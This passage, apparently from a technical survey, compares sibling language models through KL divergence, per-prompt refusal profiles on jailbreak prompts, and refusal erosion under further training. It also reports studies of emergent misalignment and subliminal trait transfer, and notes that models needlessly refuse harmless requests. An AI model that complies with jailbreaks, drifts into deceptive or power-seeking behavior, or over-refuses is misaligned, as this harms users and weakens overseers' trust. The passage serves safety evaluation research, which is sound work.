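KL(A‖B) and KL(B‖A) generally differ. Suppose A complies with a harmful request once in 10,000 tries and B once in 20. If we count only whether the model complies, KL(A‖B) is 0.051 nats and KL(B‖A) is 0.262. KL divergence weights each response by its probability under the first-named model, and A almost never produces the responses on which the two models differ most. Someone who doesn't know which sibling has the unwanted habit should therefore compute both.

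Per-token KL also requires both models to split text into the same tokens, which siblings do by definition. For models from different families, Fehlauer and colleagues suggest first converting the token probabilities to probabilities over bytes or words.

A different estimate needs only the probability of each complete text, so it works across tokenizers and suits large collections of models. Oyama and colleagues introduced it in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025). One takes a fixed set of texts and lists the log-probability that a model gives to each, which is the model's log-likelihood vector. One then subtracts from each entry the model's own average and the text's average across models, and takes half the mean squared difference between two models' lists. The averages across models cancel in that difference, so for two models the estimate comes down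 to

KL ≈ ½ × variance, over texts, of (ln p_A(text) − ln p_B(text))

If A's log-probability is 2 nats above B's on half the texts and 2 nats below it on the rest, the variance of the difference is 4 and the estimated KL is half that, or 2 nats per text. If A's log-probability is 2 nats above B's on every text, the estimate is zero. The formula gives the same estimate for KL(A‖B) and KL(B‖A), and it works best when the two models are close and the texts resemble the models' own outputs.

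### How siblings converge and diverge during training

The most detailed KL measurements between independent siblings come from Fehlauer and colleagues. They compared the next-token probabilities of five PolyPythias seeds at each of the five sizes from 14M to 410M parameters, using 4,662 positions in held-out text from the Pile. They averaged the KL over pairs of seeds and repeated this at checkpoints from step 0 to step 128,000.

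They chose KL because a correlation between two models' predictions can mislead. Two untrained networks both give every token nearly equal probability, so their KL is low, but their small deviations from equal probability are random, so their scores on individual tokens hardly correlate. If two models predict only from word frequencies and one puts more of its probability on common words, their scores correlate almost perfectly even though their probabilities differ.

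The KL between siblings went through four phases:

- Until about step 16, it barely changed, because all the models still gave nearly uniform predictions.
- From about step 16 to step 256, it fell sharply as every model learned how common each token is.
- From about step 256 to step 2,000, it rose sharply as the models began to use context, each in its own way.
- From about step 2,000 on, it declined slowly in the larger models. In the smallest it levelled off, and those siblings ended training about as far apart as they had been before it began.

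The loss fell throughout, so in the third phase the models' predictions diverged from each other even as they became more accurate. The fourth phase began around when the models became noticeably better at using earlier parts of a long text. Fehlauer and colleagues link this to the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what followed. They suggest that these heads may also stabilize training, but the only evidence is that the two happen together.

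Pythia's learning rate rises over the first 1,430 steps, which cover the first two phases and most of the third. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that this may affect the pattern, so the early turning points call for caution. Seed 3, one of the two runs with loss spikes, is in four of the ten 410M pairs, so typical 410M siblings are probably closer to each other than the reported average suggests.

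The phases also appeared when the researchers replaced ordinary text with pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For each pair, they normalized each model's probabilities for the two sentences to sum to one, then computed the KL divergence between the models' resulting distributions. Results from the MultiBERTs were consistent with the last two phases, but the first two could not be observed because there are no public checkpoints between steps 0 and 20,000.

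Averages over all tokens hide large differences between contexts. Siblings agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as determiners and pronouns. They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they diverged more at the end of training than at the start. In a list of sample tokens, the lowest divergences were near 0.01, mostly on word endings like "ptions" that the preceding letters almost completely determine. Mid-range values were about 0.41, and the highest was 2.87, for the capitalized fragment "LEY".

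The results give some reason to expect siblings to diverge on unusual requests too, but they concern rare tokens, because Fehlauer and colleagues sorted their contexts by the next or previous token. A refusal depends on a rare situation and usually opens with very common words, such as "I" or "Sorry". All the models in the study were also base models evaluated on ordinary English text.

### How large is the KL between seeds?

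A KL of 0.1 means little without reference values, which Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) provide in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They computed log-likelihood vectors on up to 10,000 Pile texts, which averaged 972 bytes, and converted the estimated KL to bits per byte. The medians below include comparisons of models before and after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory.

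| What differs between the two models | Median KL (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 training steps, late in a Pythia run | 0.011 |
| 1,000 training steps, early in a Pythia run | 0.067 |
| Seed (Pythia-410M) | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| 8-bit quantization | 0.44 |
| Size (Pythia, 410M to 6.9B) | 0.48 |
| 4-bit quantization | 0.49 |
| Random pair from the same family | 0.95 |
| Random pair from any family | 2.2 |

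At four bytes per token, the figure for different seeds is about a third of a nat per token. Independent siblings are about eleven times as far apart as two late checkpoints of one run, but much closer together than models of different sizes.

The seed figure leaves out seeds 3 and 4, whose KL from every other 410M run was clearly larger. Kishino and colleagues conclude that KL can help identify runs that went wrong. This is useful, but these two runs also had loss spikes and unusual accuracy, so they could be identified without KL. Detecting a disposition that leaves the loss unchanged would be a harder test.

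The rest of the table suggests that KL on ordinary text is a poor guide to how much a difference between models matters. Fine-tuning can turn a base model into an assistant that refuses requests, yet its median KL is slightly lower than that from rounding the weights to 8 bits. The figures are only loosely comparable because the fine-tuning figure comes from 66 pairs of models, the quantization figure from 50 popular models and the seed figure from a single small architecture.

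The log-likelihood vectors contain more information than the KL computed from them. Among Llama 2 models, 8-bit quantization changed the log-probabilities of the texts in nearly the same pattern each time, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 means an identical pattern). For models drawn at random across families, the similarity was 0.67. Two pairs of siblings might have the same KL but differ on entirely different texts, so the differences on each text are worth keeping.

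KL is at least a better guide to behavior than distance between weights. Kishino and colleagues found that late in Pythia training, the squared distance between the current weights and those of an earlier checkpoint grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The KL grew only as about the 0.2 power of that number, so ten times as many steps multiplied the KL by about 1.6. Much of the change in the weights hardly affected the model's predictions on the test texts.

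### Rare prompts barely change the average

The KL estimates in the table are precise. Kishino and colleagues estimate the average KL between the original 410M run and seven of its siblings at 0.11 bits per byte, with a standard error of 0.0024. When they drew 10,000 new texts from the Pile, the KLs between checkpoints of one model correlated at 0.99 with the original estimates. They did not examine how the results change with a different kind of text.

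This precision is of little help with a disposition that depends on rare prompts. Suppose two siblings have a KL of 0.05 nats on ordinary prompts and 1 nat on the 1 prompt in 10,000 that asks for something harmful. The average is

0.9999 × 0.05 + 0.0001 × 1 = 0.050095 nats

Without the harmful prompts, the average KL divergence would be 0.05 instead of 0.050095. That difference is 0.19% of the average, while the standard error in the Pythia comparison was about 2%. A larger sample of ordinary prompts would reduce the error, but even with an exact average, no one could tell which prompts the extra 0.000095 came from.

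Cleaning the data can make rare differences between siblings even harder to find. Kishino and colleagues removed the 300 texts whose log-probability jumped most between consecutive checkpoints and raised the lowest 2% of log-probabilities to a common floor. This was sensible for their purpose, since the text with the largest jump was a meaningless string of repeated symbols. But someone looking for rare differences should examine the outlying texts before discarding them.

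Testers can fix this by changing the mix of prompts. If half the test prompts are harmful, the average KL in the example rises to 0.525 nats. Reporting harmful and ordinary prompts separately gives 1 nat and 0.05 nats. Either approach works only if the tester thinks of the right kind of prompt. Harmful requests won't reveal that a sibling flatters users about their poetry.

### Refusals that differ only in wording

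Even on well-chosen prompts, a high KL need not mean a different disposition. Consider four models answering the same harmful request. Model A opens with "Sorry" and refuses with probability 0.9, and otherwise opens with "Sure" and complies. Model B does the same with the probabilities reversed. At the first token,

KL(A‖B) = 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 1.76 nats

Models C and D always refuse. C opens with "Sorry" with probability 0.9 and "Unfortunately" with probability 0.1, and D has those probabilities reversed. The arithmetic is the same, so KL(C‖D) is also 1.76 nats, even though both models refuse every time.

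Computing KL over the full response instead of just the first token does not help distinguish the two pairs. If A and B continue identically after the same first token, and C and D do too, the response-level KL stays at 1.76 nats for both pairs.

The two pairs differ in the meaning of their responses. For each model, we can add up the probabilities of all responses that refuse and of all that comply, then compute the KL between the two models' totals. This KL is still 1.76 nats for A and B, but zero for C and D. Grouping responses can never raise the KL.

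A low response-level KL is therefore more informative than a high one. By Pinsker's inequality, two models' refusal rates on a prompt cannot differ by more than the square root of half the KL in nats. With a response-level KL of 0.02, the rates differ by at most 10 percentage points, however the replies are worded, though the models' internal representations may still be quite different. Independent siblings rarely have a KL that low over a whole reply. At a third of a nat per token, a 100-token reply has a KL of 33 nats, which is too high for the inequality to limit the difference in refusal rates.

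### Measurements on harmful prompts

Few researchers seem to have measured KL divergence between siblings on harmful prompts. The closest published results are for a slightly different comparison, between a fine-tuned model and its parent.

*DataShield* (2026) describes a method for filtering out benign training examples that nevertheless weaken a model's safety training. It reports per-token KL between fine-tuned models and the aligned model they started from, on a set of harmful requests called HEx-PHI. Models fine-tuned on examples with a low estimated risk stayed close to the aligned model. This measurement focuses on the prompts where a loss of refusal would appear, unlike an average over web text.

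*SafeCOMM* (2025) gives another reason to look at each token position separately. It compares models fine-tuned on telecommunications data with their unaligned base models on harmful telecom prompts. The KL was high for the first few tokens of the reply and then dropped quickly. The paper interprets this to mean that the models' remaining safety training affected only the opening, so a model might begin with "I cannot" and then answer.

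Averaging over a whole reply would mostly hide such a difference. If the KL between two models is 1.76 nats at the first token and zero over the next 99, the average is 0.018 nats per token, well below the typical difference between seeds on ordinary text. Reporting the first few positions separately is therefore better for prompts that call for a refusal.

Two siblings' distances from their parents cannot replace the KL between the siblings, because the two may have moved in different directions. In a partial example, Lu and colleagues gave two forked siblings the same further training on preference data and measured how far each moved from its own starting point, using an approximate KL that covers only the most likely tokens. On held-out replies, the sibling whose earlier training ended with web text moved by 0.0162 per token, and the one whose earlier training ended with safety text moved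 by 0.0146. The first sibling's refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points and the second's by 24. The sibling with the smaller KL also had the smaller drop in refusals, but the 0.0016 difference in KL was not enough to predict the eight-point gap.

### What better prompts and grouping can repair

Researchers can measure rare behaviors by choosing prompts that elicit them, and they can group responses by meaning so that differences in wording don't count as differences in behavior. The log-likelihood method allows this choice of prompts directly. Kishino and colleagues point out that adding more texts from a particular domain can sharpen the comparison there. For refusal, those texts could be harmful requests followed by replies.

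The two-sentence method that Fehlauer and colleagues used for grammar could be adapted to measure part of the difference in how models respond to harmful requests. One could write a refusal and a compliant reply to each request, compute each model's probability for both, and compare the compliant reply's share of the total across models. This requires no sampling, so it could reveal a shift in compliance from one in a million to one in a thousand. However, the two fixed replies stand in for every possible refusal and compliant reply. If a model would normally refuse in other words, it gives both replies tiny probabilities, and their ratio may be a poor guide to what it would actually do.

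A more faithful method samples many replies and has a judge sort them by meaning. Chang and colleagues did this with 20 replies per prompt, though they compared non-refusal rates and did not compute KL divergence. Sorting again introduces the judge's errors and the risk that a broad category hides deception.

KL is also an awkward way to compare such small counts. If model A complies in 0 of 20 replies and model B in 3 of 20, KL(B‖A) computed from those counts is infinite, because B sometimes complies and A never did in this sample. Adding 0.5 to each model's counts of compliances and refusals brings it down to 0.19 nats, but a different correction would give a different number. Comparing the refusal rates directly, 100% and 85%, avoids the problem.

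## Comparing refusal rates prompt by prompt

The refusal rate on a single prompt is weak evidence about a model, but sibling models can be compared on thousands of prompts at once. A model's refusal profile is the list of its refusal rates on each prompt in a fixed set. Two siblings can have different profiles even when their average refusal rates are equal, and comparing the profiles shows which prompts they differ on.

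Chang and colleagues used such profiles to test whether a second pretraining run on the same data, followed by the same safety training, would produce a model vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

### Building the profiles

The study used the 75 DataDecide base models described earlier, three from each of 25 data recipes. A data recipe is a source corpus and the choices made in filtering, deduplicating and mixing it. Each base model went through the same post-training with two seeds, which changed only the order of the training examples, producing 150 models. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on Tülu 3, a public mixture in which about 111,000 of 866,000 examples concern safety, and continued with training on pairs of better and worse responses.

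Every model answered the same 6,226 prompts 20 times each. The main results come from 3,212 jailbreak prompts, and the rest are 1,240 plainly worded harmful requests and 1,774 harmless ones. The researchers had already removed prompts that overlapped with the post-training data. Simple rules screened out incoherent replies, and a classifier called WildGuard then labeled each remaining reply as a refusal or a non-refusal.

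A model's profile lists the share of non-refusals for each prompt. To compare two models, Chang and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between their profiles. The correlation is 1 if the two models' rates rise together along a straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation.

### Correcting for a limited number of replies

A model that complies half the time on a prompt will comply in about 10 of 20 replies, but 7 or 13 would not be surprising. So even two identical models would have slightly different measured profiles, with a correlation below 1.

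To correct for this, one first estimates each profile's reliability, which is the correlation to expect between two profiles of the same model from separate sets of 20 replies. Chang and colleagues split each model's replies into two sets of ten and correlated the two resulting profiles. Ten replies are noisier than twenty, so they adjusted that correlation, h, with a standard formula:

reliability = 2h ÷ (1 + h)

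For example, if the two halves correlate at 0.896, the reliability is 0.945. The corrected correlation between models A and B is then

corrected = raw ÷ √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Among models from the study's main data recipe, post-training twins had an average raw correlation of 0.930, and the reliabilities were near 0.945. Dividing the correlation by the reliability gives a corrected correlation of 0.984. For independent siblings, the same correction raised the correlation from 0.767 to 0.811.

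Chang and colleagues tested the correction directly by post-training twelve models a second time, each from the same base model and with the same seed, changing only how the GPUs divided the work. The raw correlation between each model and its repeat averaged 0.945, and the corrected correlation was 0.9999. Because the corrected measure has almost no noise, the 0.984 between twins reflects a small but real effect of the post-training seed.

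The correction works for whole profiles but does not make individual rates more precise. If two identical models each comply half the time on a prompt, the gap between their measured rates has a standard error of 16 percentage points. On 3,212 such prompts, about 160 would show a gap of more than 31 points by chance. Anyone who picks out the prompts with the largest gaps should therefore measure them again on new replies.

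Chang and colleagues used half of each model's replies to choose its 322 most successful jailbreaks and the other half to measure its compliance rate on them. On these prompts, a post-training twin complied 99.4% as often as the model they were chosen for, an independent sibling 93.1% as often, and a model from another data recipe 91.9% as often.

### Which jailbreaks succeed

The table gives the corrected correlations, averaged over the 25 recipes.

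| Pair of models | Jailbreak prompts | Plain harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training twins | 0.984 | 0.990 | 0.987 |
| Independent siblings | 0.811 | 0.890 | 0.867 |
| Models from different data recipes | 0.779 | 0.861 | 0.844 |

On jailbreaks, changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The pretraining run mattered more than the fine-tuning seed in all 25 recipes, the reverse of what Zhong and colleagues found for BERT. Even the least similar twins had a correlation of 0.966, well above the 0.857 for the most similar independent siblings.

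The data recipe has a small effect on average, but one corpus was a clear exception. It kept only the top 3% of documents according to a classifier of educational quality. Models trained on it correlated at 0.794 with their independent siblings but at only 0.647 with models from other recipes. For this corpus, changing the data lowered the correlation by about 0.15, nearly as much as the 0.18 drop from a new pretraining run.

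Even the correlation of 0.811 overstates how alike independent siblings are, because some prompts are easy or hard for every model. Chang and colleagues removed much of this shared pattern for 1,212 of the prompts, each of which combines one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 jailbreak templates. For each model, they estimated the average effect of every request and every template and subtracted both. The remainder reflects how well a particular request and template work together. On this remainder, twins still correlated at 0.946, but independent siblings correlated at only 0.421 and models from different recipes at 0.365.

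The ranking of the attack templates also changed between pretraining runs. The template with the highest success rate on one model also had the highest rate on the other in 67% of post-training twin pairs, but in only 27% of independent sibling pairs. If a developer blocks the template that works best on one model, a different one may work best on the next pretraining run.

### What twins have in common

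Post-training twins share a finished base model and therefore its pretraining seed. The same-seed reruns described earlier correlated at 0.844, which shows that the seed accounts for little of the twins' resemblance. Chang and colleagues also separated the seed's effects on initial weights and data order by pretraining two more models. One used the initial weights of released run 1 and the data order of released run 2, and the other used the reverse combination. Pairs that shared only the initial weights and pairs that shared only the data order both correlated at 0.822, compared with 0.823 for pairs that shared neither.

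This comparison could miss a small effect because it uses only four base models, and their pairwise correlations ranged from 0.793 to 0.851 for reasons unrelated to what they shared. But the effect of a shared initialization or data order is far too small to explain the 0.985 correlation between twins from the same recipe.

In a short test, GPU rounding made at least 93 of the 99 blocks of weights differ between same-seed runs after a single training step. By the end of pretraining, the distance between the first rerun's weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between two runs with different seeds. On harmless requests, the reruns' profiles correlated at 0.819, slightly below the 0.851 for independent siblings from the same recipe.

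A profile is distinctive enough to identify a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of 75 runs as a reference, then matched each run's other model to the reference with the most similar profile. All 75 matches were correct. With a random set of 50 prompts, 98% were correct on average. They also tried to identify the data recipe of runs that had no model among the references. Only 24 of 50 of these matches were correct, though guessing would have given about two.

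Identifying a run is easier than finding a dangerous difference, because many small differences can add up to a unique pattern even if none of them matters much. Chang and colleagues tested identification only between models with the same post-training recipe, so a profile may not identify a run after it has been fine-tuned differently.

### Equal averages and different profiles

Suppose model A complies 90% of the time on half of the prompts and 10% of the time on the other half, while model B does the opposite. Both comply 50% of the time overall, yet their rates differ by 80 percentage points on every prompt. Comparing only the averages would miss this difference.

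A milder version of this occurs in the study, where the pair of models with closer average non-refusal rates had less similar profiles across prompts. Two independent siblings from the main recipe averaged 47.9% and 48.2%, but models built on those two base models correlated at only about 0.83. Two post-training twins averaged 47.9% and 51.2%, but twins from that base model correlated at 0.984.

One can convert these correlations into percentage-point differences between models. If two models' refusal rates have the same mean and variance across prompts, the mean squared difference between their rates is 2 × variance × (1 − correlation). The variance across jailbreak prompts was 0.122 for the 1B models from the main recipe. For independent siblings, with a correlation of 0.814, this gives a typical difference of √(2 × 0.122 × 0.186) = 0.21, or 21 points per prompt. For twins, with a correlation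 of 0.985, it gives 6 points.

Complete reversals, in which one model complied at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10%, were rare. They occurred on about 0.2% of prompts for independent siblings, or roughly 7 of the 3,211 prompts in that analysis, and in one of 240,825 comparisons for twins. Independent siblings therefore seem to differ in how readily they comply across many different prompts, and seldom respond in opposite ways to the same prompt.

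Correlation ignores differences in level. If B complied 10 percentage points more often than A on every prompt, their profiles would correlate perfectly. Correlation can also miss a rare difference. Two otherwise identical models that behaved in opposite ways on 3 of the 3,212 prompts would still correlate at about 0.996. A comparison of profiles should therefore include the average rates and the prompts with the largest gaps, as well as the correlation.

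The data recipe considerably affects how often jailbreaks succeed but has little influence on which ones do. It explained 49% of the variance in average non-refusal rate among the 150 models, while the base model within a recipe explained 32% and the post-training seed 19%.

These percentages are rough. The 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%. With a second judge, Qwen3Guard, the order reversed, to 23% for the recipe and 49% for the base model. On harmless requests, the base model explained 72% of the variance and the recipe 12%, so how often a model needlessly refuses may depend more on the particular pretraining run than on the data.

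A single model is therefore a poor guide to its recipe. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, the ranking was the reverse of the ranking by six-model averages 23.4% of the time.

### Errors by the judge

The judge greatly overstated how often the models complied. Two of the paper's authors labeled 400 replies from the 150 models by hand, without seeing the judge's labels. They agreed with only about half of the judge's non-refusal labels, and most of the others were on replies that were refusals. The judge missed only 2% of the replies that the authors considered compliant. Correcting for these errors lowered the average non-refusal rate on jailbreaks from 0.528 to 0.278.

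An error that scales all of a model's refusal rates by the same factor leaves correlations unchanged. Errors that depend on wording would be more worrying. Post-training twins often write nearly identical replies, so the judge might misclassify the same refusal in both and make the twins look more alike than they are.

To check this, the two authors labeled three replies from each of four models to each of 100 jailbreak prompts, 1,200 replies in total. With these human labels, twins correlated at 0.635 and independent siblings at 0.479, a difference of 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). Both correlations are low because three replies per prompt are very noisy and they did not correct for the noise here. On the same replies, the judge's labels gave a difference of 0.203.

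The gap between twins and independent siblings therefore doesn't depend on the judge, but its size is uncertain because the judge may have added anywhere from 0 to 0.157 to it. The human labels are also imperfect, since the two authors often disagreed about whether a reply was a refusal (Cohen's κ = 0.65) and one of them had registered the study's predictions. Each author's labels alone still gave a positive difference (0.144 and 0.124).

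### Small models from one family

The gap for the main recipe barely changed, from 0.175 to 0.178, when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in Tülu 3 with examples from other public datasets. The gap was also present in smaller models, at 0.204 for 150M parameters and 0.211 for 300M, compared with 0.171 for 1B.

Nobody knows whether this result holds in models hundreds of times larger. All the base models come from the DataDecide suite, and their post-training did not include the reinforcement learning that many assistants receive. Extensive safety training might make siblings more alike by teaching all of them to refuse nearly everything in the test set. It would also make the profiles harder to compare, because the correlation between two lists of almost all zeros depends on a handful of prompts. Testers would need harder prompts for such models, or many more replies to each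 prompt.

The profile also doesn't explain why two siblings differ. Chang and colleagues examined the models' activations as well, and found that part of the difference corresponds to a single direction in them.

### Fine-tuning seeds and average harmfulness

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, studied forked siblings that differ only in fine-tuning seed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two ordinary instruction datasets that contained no safety questions, using five seeds for each pairing of model and dataset. They measured how many of 440 harmful requests each fine-tuned model fulfilled.

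Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, but the amount varied with the seed. The widest range among their many settings was between one seed that scored 0.73 and another that scored 0.82. Part of this range comes from randomness in the replies, because the models did not always choose their most probable next token. In the study by Chang and colleagues, average rates varied between post-training seeds with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, which would give a typical range of about 5 points among five seeds. The two results are therefore compatible. Fraser and colleagues compared average scores across seeds, so their results don't show whether the seeds also changed which requests the models fulfilled.

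Toxicity scores show differences that refusal labels leave out. When asked to write political insults, a Llama model and a Mistral model both gave replies that the judge counted as compliance. A separate classifier rated the toxicity of the Llama reply at 0.04 and the Mistral reply at 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two siblings could likewise have the same refusal profile while one gives far more harmful answers.

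### Profiles of other dispositions

The same approach works for any behavior that can be scored prompt by prompt. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) applies it to 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the question pulls the answer toward it. The score for each bias compares a model's average answers with and without the misleading element, on a scale from −1 to 1.

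Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets with three seeds. They checked whether bias scores were more alike for models with the same pretraining or for models with the same instruction data. Models with the same pretraining were on average 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with 4% for models with the same instruction data. The fine-tuning seed had a modest effect on average, though some biases nearly vanished with one seed and were strong with another.

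Like the jailbreak results, this result suggests that a model's behavior depends more on its base model than on the data used in post-training. But OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and pretraining data, so they are not siblings. The experiment cannot show whether a second pretraining run of OLMo would produce a model with the same biases.

The work on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations, is closer to deception. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models to write insecure code, with two seeds each, and compared them with versions fine-tuned on secure code. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings on themes such as deception, power seeking and violence, and a judge scored how aligned each completion was from 0 to 10.

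After training on insecure code, two of the 12 models scored significantly worse with both seeds, and three with only one. Llama-3.1-70B's score dropped by 0.99 points with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the larger drop was statistically significant. A significant drop with only one seed is weaker evidence of divergence than it sounds, because the two seeds' results may not differ significantly from each other.

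Some of the variation between seeds may come from when misalignment appears. Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds, but showed no significant misalignment up to step 24 of training with one seed and up to step 12 with the other. Someone comparing the two siblings at step 20 might conclude that only one was prone to misalignment.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's activations on the test prompts before narrow fine-tuning can predict its detailed alignment scores afterward. This suggests that a model's behavior on particular prompts depends partly on its state before fine-tuning. The paper also tried different learning schedules, looking for runs with similar or lower training loss but better alignment, and found no strong examples, so changing how a model trains does not always produce a behavioral difference that the training loss doesn't reveal.

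Like an average refusal rate, an overall misalignment rate can hide differences between models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) scores eight kinds of misaligned behavior separately and finds that fine-tuned models with the same overall rate can be misaligned in different ways. It compares fine-tuning datasets, but one could score sibling runs the same way.

A sycophancy profile would be straightforward to build by recording, for each question, how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects. A deception profile would be harder to build, because a judge that reads only the reply cannot tell a lie from a mistake. The test would have to include evidence of what information the model had, for instance by asking for the same fact when the model has no reason to mislead.

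## Giving both runs the same further training

The measures so far compare two models without training them further. But a base model has few settled dispositions to compare, because it has not yet learned to act as an assistant. Two siblings may behave alike at that stage and diverge only when both receive the same further training.

To test for this, one measures a behavior in both siblings, applies an identical update to a copy of each, and measures the behavior again. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two changes:

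response gap = (A before − A after) − (B before − B after)

Comparing the runs only after the further training can mislead. If A's refusal rate falls from 90% to 60% and B's from 70% to 60%, they end up equal even though A's rate fell three times as far. If B's rate instead falls from 70% to 40%, the runs end up with the same 20-point gap they had before the training.

Research on unlearning, which means removing a capability from a trained model, shows that this test can find differences that don't appear in the models' outputs. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) starts from an "oracle" model that never learned an unwanted capability. The researchers trained two other models to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities, one starting from random weights and the other from a model that had the capability. Both came to match the oracle almost perfectly. The researchers then trained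 all three models on the unwanted material for 500 steps, and the model that once had the capability regained it much faster than the other two learned it. However, this is a difference in ability, and the two models trained to match the oracle started much further apart than siblings do.

### Equal refusal before training, unequal refusal after

Lu and colleagues ran the test on refusal, using their six branches of OLMo-2-1B, which differ only in the final 500 million tokens of pretraining. They gave each branch supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same 100,000 examples, some of which taught it to refuse, and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better response in a pair relative to the worse one. The 60,000 pairs rewarded general helpfulness, so any loss of refusal was a side effect.

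They call the drop in refusal rate from SFT to the end of DPO *erosion*. A branch's *protection* is the web-text branch's erosion minus that branch's own erosion, which is the response gap defined above. The table gives refusal rates averaged over three sets of harmful requests and three post-training seeds. The rates after DPO follow from the other two columns.

| Final 500M tokens | After SFT | After DPO | Erosion (points) |
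|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 49.8% | 37.8 |
| Web text | 89.5% | 57.3% | 32.2 |
| Safety text | 88.2% | 64.2% | 24.0 |

The safety branch started 1.3 points below the web branch and ended 6.9 points above it, so its protection was 8.2 points (standard deviation 0.9 across seeds). Its final training text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of them. Training on refusal phrases probably does not explain the result, because a branch trained on discussions of norms had more of those phrases in its text and gained no consistent protection. Synthetic educational text gave partial protection, while mathematics and a second web corpus gave none.

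The branches may not have been perfectly matched before DPO. Lu and colleagues found no significant difference between the safety branch and any other after SFT, but tests with three seeds per branch have little power to detect one. Their joint comparison of all six branches gave an F statistic of 3.3, which for six groups of three corresponds to a p-value just under 0.05. After DPO, the F statistic was 16.4 (p = 0.00005), so the branches clearly moved apart.

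### Did the update move both branches equally?

Lu and colleagues checked whether the safety branch kept its refusals simply because DPO changed its weights less than the other branch's. In the one seed they examined, the size of the weight change relative to the weights was 0.00167 for both branches. This rules out a smaller change as the explanation in that seed, but the changes could still have differed in direction.

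Their reinforcement learning experiment is a better control. They rewarded both branches for correctly computing the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and accuracy rose from near zero to 59.4% in the web branch and 58.7% in the safety branch. Refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. On a second arithmetic task, the web branch reached 40.0% accuracy and lost 18.2 points of refusal, while the safety branch reached 39.8% and lost 10.5. The branches learned each task about equally well, but refusal, which the reward did not measure, fell more in the web branch.

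The difference may have been detectable before the update. Lu and colleagues used greedy decoding, so two siblings that refuse a request with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 would typically both count as refusing. If an update then lowers the log-odds of refusing by 1 in both, the probabilities fall to 0.77 and 0.36, and only the second sibling appears to change its behavior. Sampling many replies after SFT would have revealed this difference without further training. The study also matched the branches on average refusal rates, so they may already have differed in which requests they refused.

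### How far the result extends

The effect shrank as the final window became a smaller part of pretraining. When the runs forked at 49 billion tokens, protection was 9.1 points on the unfiltered prompts. At 504 billion it was 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds, and at 4 trillion it was about 0.5. A ceiling also limited the measurable difference at 4 trillion, since both branches still refused over 99% of one prompt set after DPO.

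Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B, where the refusal rate fell by 25.3 points in the web branch and 10.5 in the safety branch. The two started at 84.3% and 79.6%, so they were less well matched than the OLMo branches.

The OLMo safety branch refused more often, but this was not always better behavior, because it also refused more harmless or borderline requests. A classifier's harmfulness ratings of the replies differed at most weakly between the two branches. The branches' ranking on sycophancy changed with the scoring method, so the study gives no evidence that the final window affected sycophancy.

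### Differences in data and differences in seed

The six branches differ in data as well as in training history, which limits what we can learn from them about seeds. Lu and colleagues varied the seed during post-training and evaluation but did not compare two branches trained on the same final corpus with different seeds. Their experiment shows that the last 1% of pretraining data can produce an eight-point response gap, but siblings that differ only in seed might have a gap that large or none.

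One of their controls is closer to a change of seed. They trained two branches on the same web text and the same safety text, in opposite orders. Erosion on the three prompt sets was 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points when the safety text came last, and 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points when it came first. So a change of order alone can alter how a model responds to later training. But this control swapped two blocks of 500 million tokens, while a new seed usually shuffles the whole corpus, so both runs end training on a similar mixture.

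Chang and colleagues also gave every base model the same post-training, and found that independent siblings ended up refusing different prompts. Their base models had not been trained to refuse, so the study measures how siblings acquire refusal and provides little evidence about how well they keep it.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A teacher model instructed to love cats continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student may then answer "cat" more often when asked for its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues found this when teacher and student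 shared a base model, but not when they were initialized independently.

A toy model illustrates their explanation, which is based on gradients. The model has two weights, u and v, both starting at 0. Its number output is u + v, and its preference for cats is u. Raising u to 1 creates a teacher whose number output is also 1. A student starting from u = v = 0 is trained only to output that number. Both weights affect the output equally, so gradient descent raises them equally and stops at u = v = 0.5. The student has acquired half of the teacher's preference for cats from data that contains only numbers.

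Now take a student whose number output is v − u instead. It also learns to output 1, but with u = −0.5 and v = 0.5, which lowers its preference for cats. The same data has the opposite effect because this student's weights connect numbers and cats differently.

More generally, let Δ be a small change that turned the shared starting model into the teacher, and let J be the matrix of how strongly each weight affects each output at that starting point. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student minimizes half the squared difference with learning rate η, its first step is ηJᵀJΔ, and the overlap of that step with the teacher's change is

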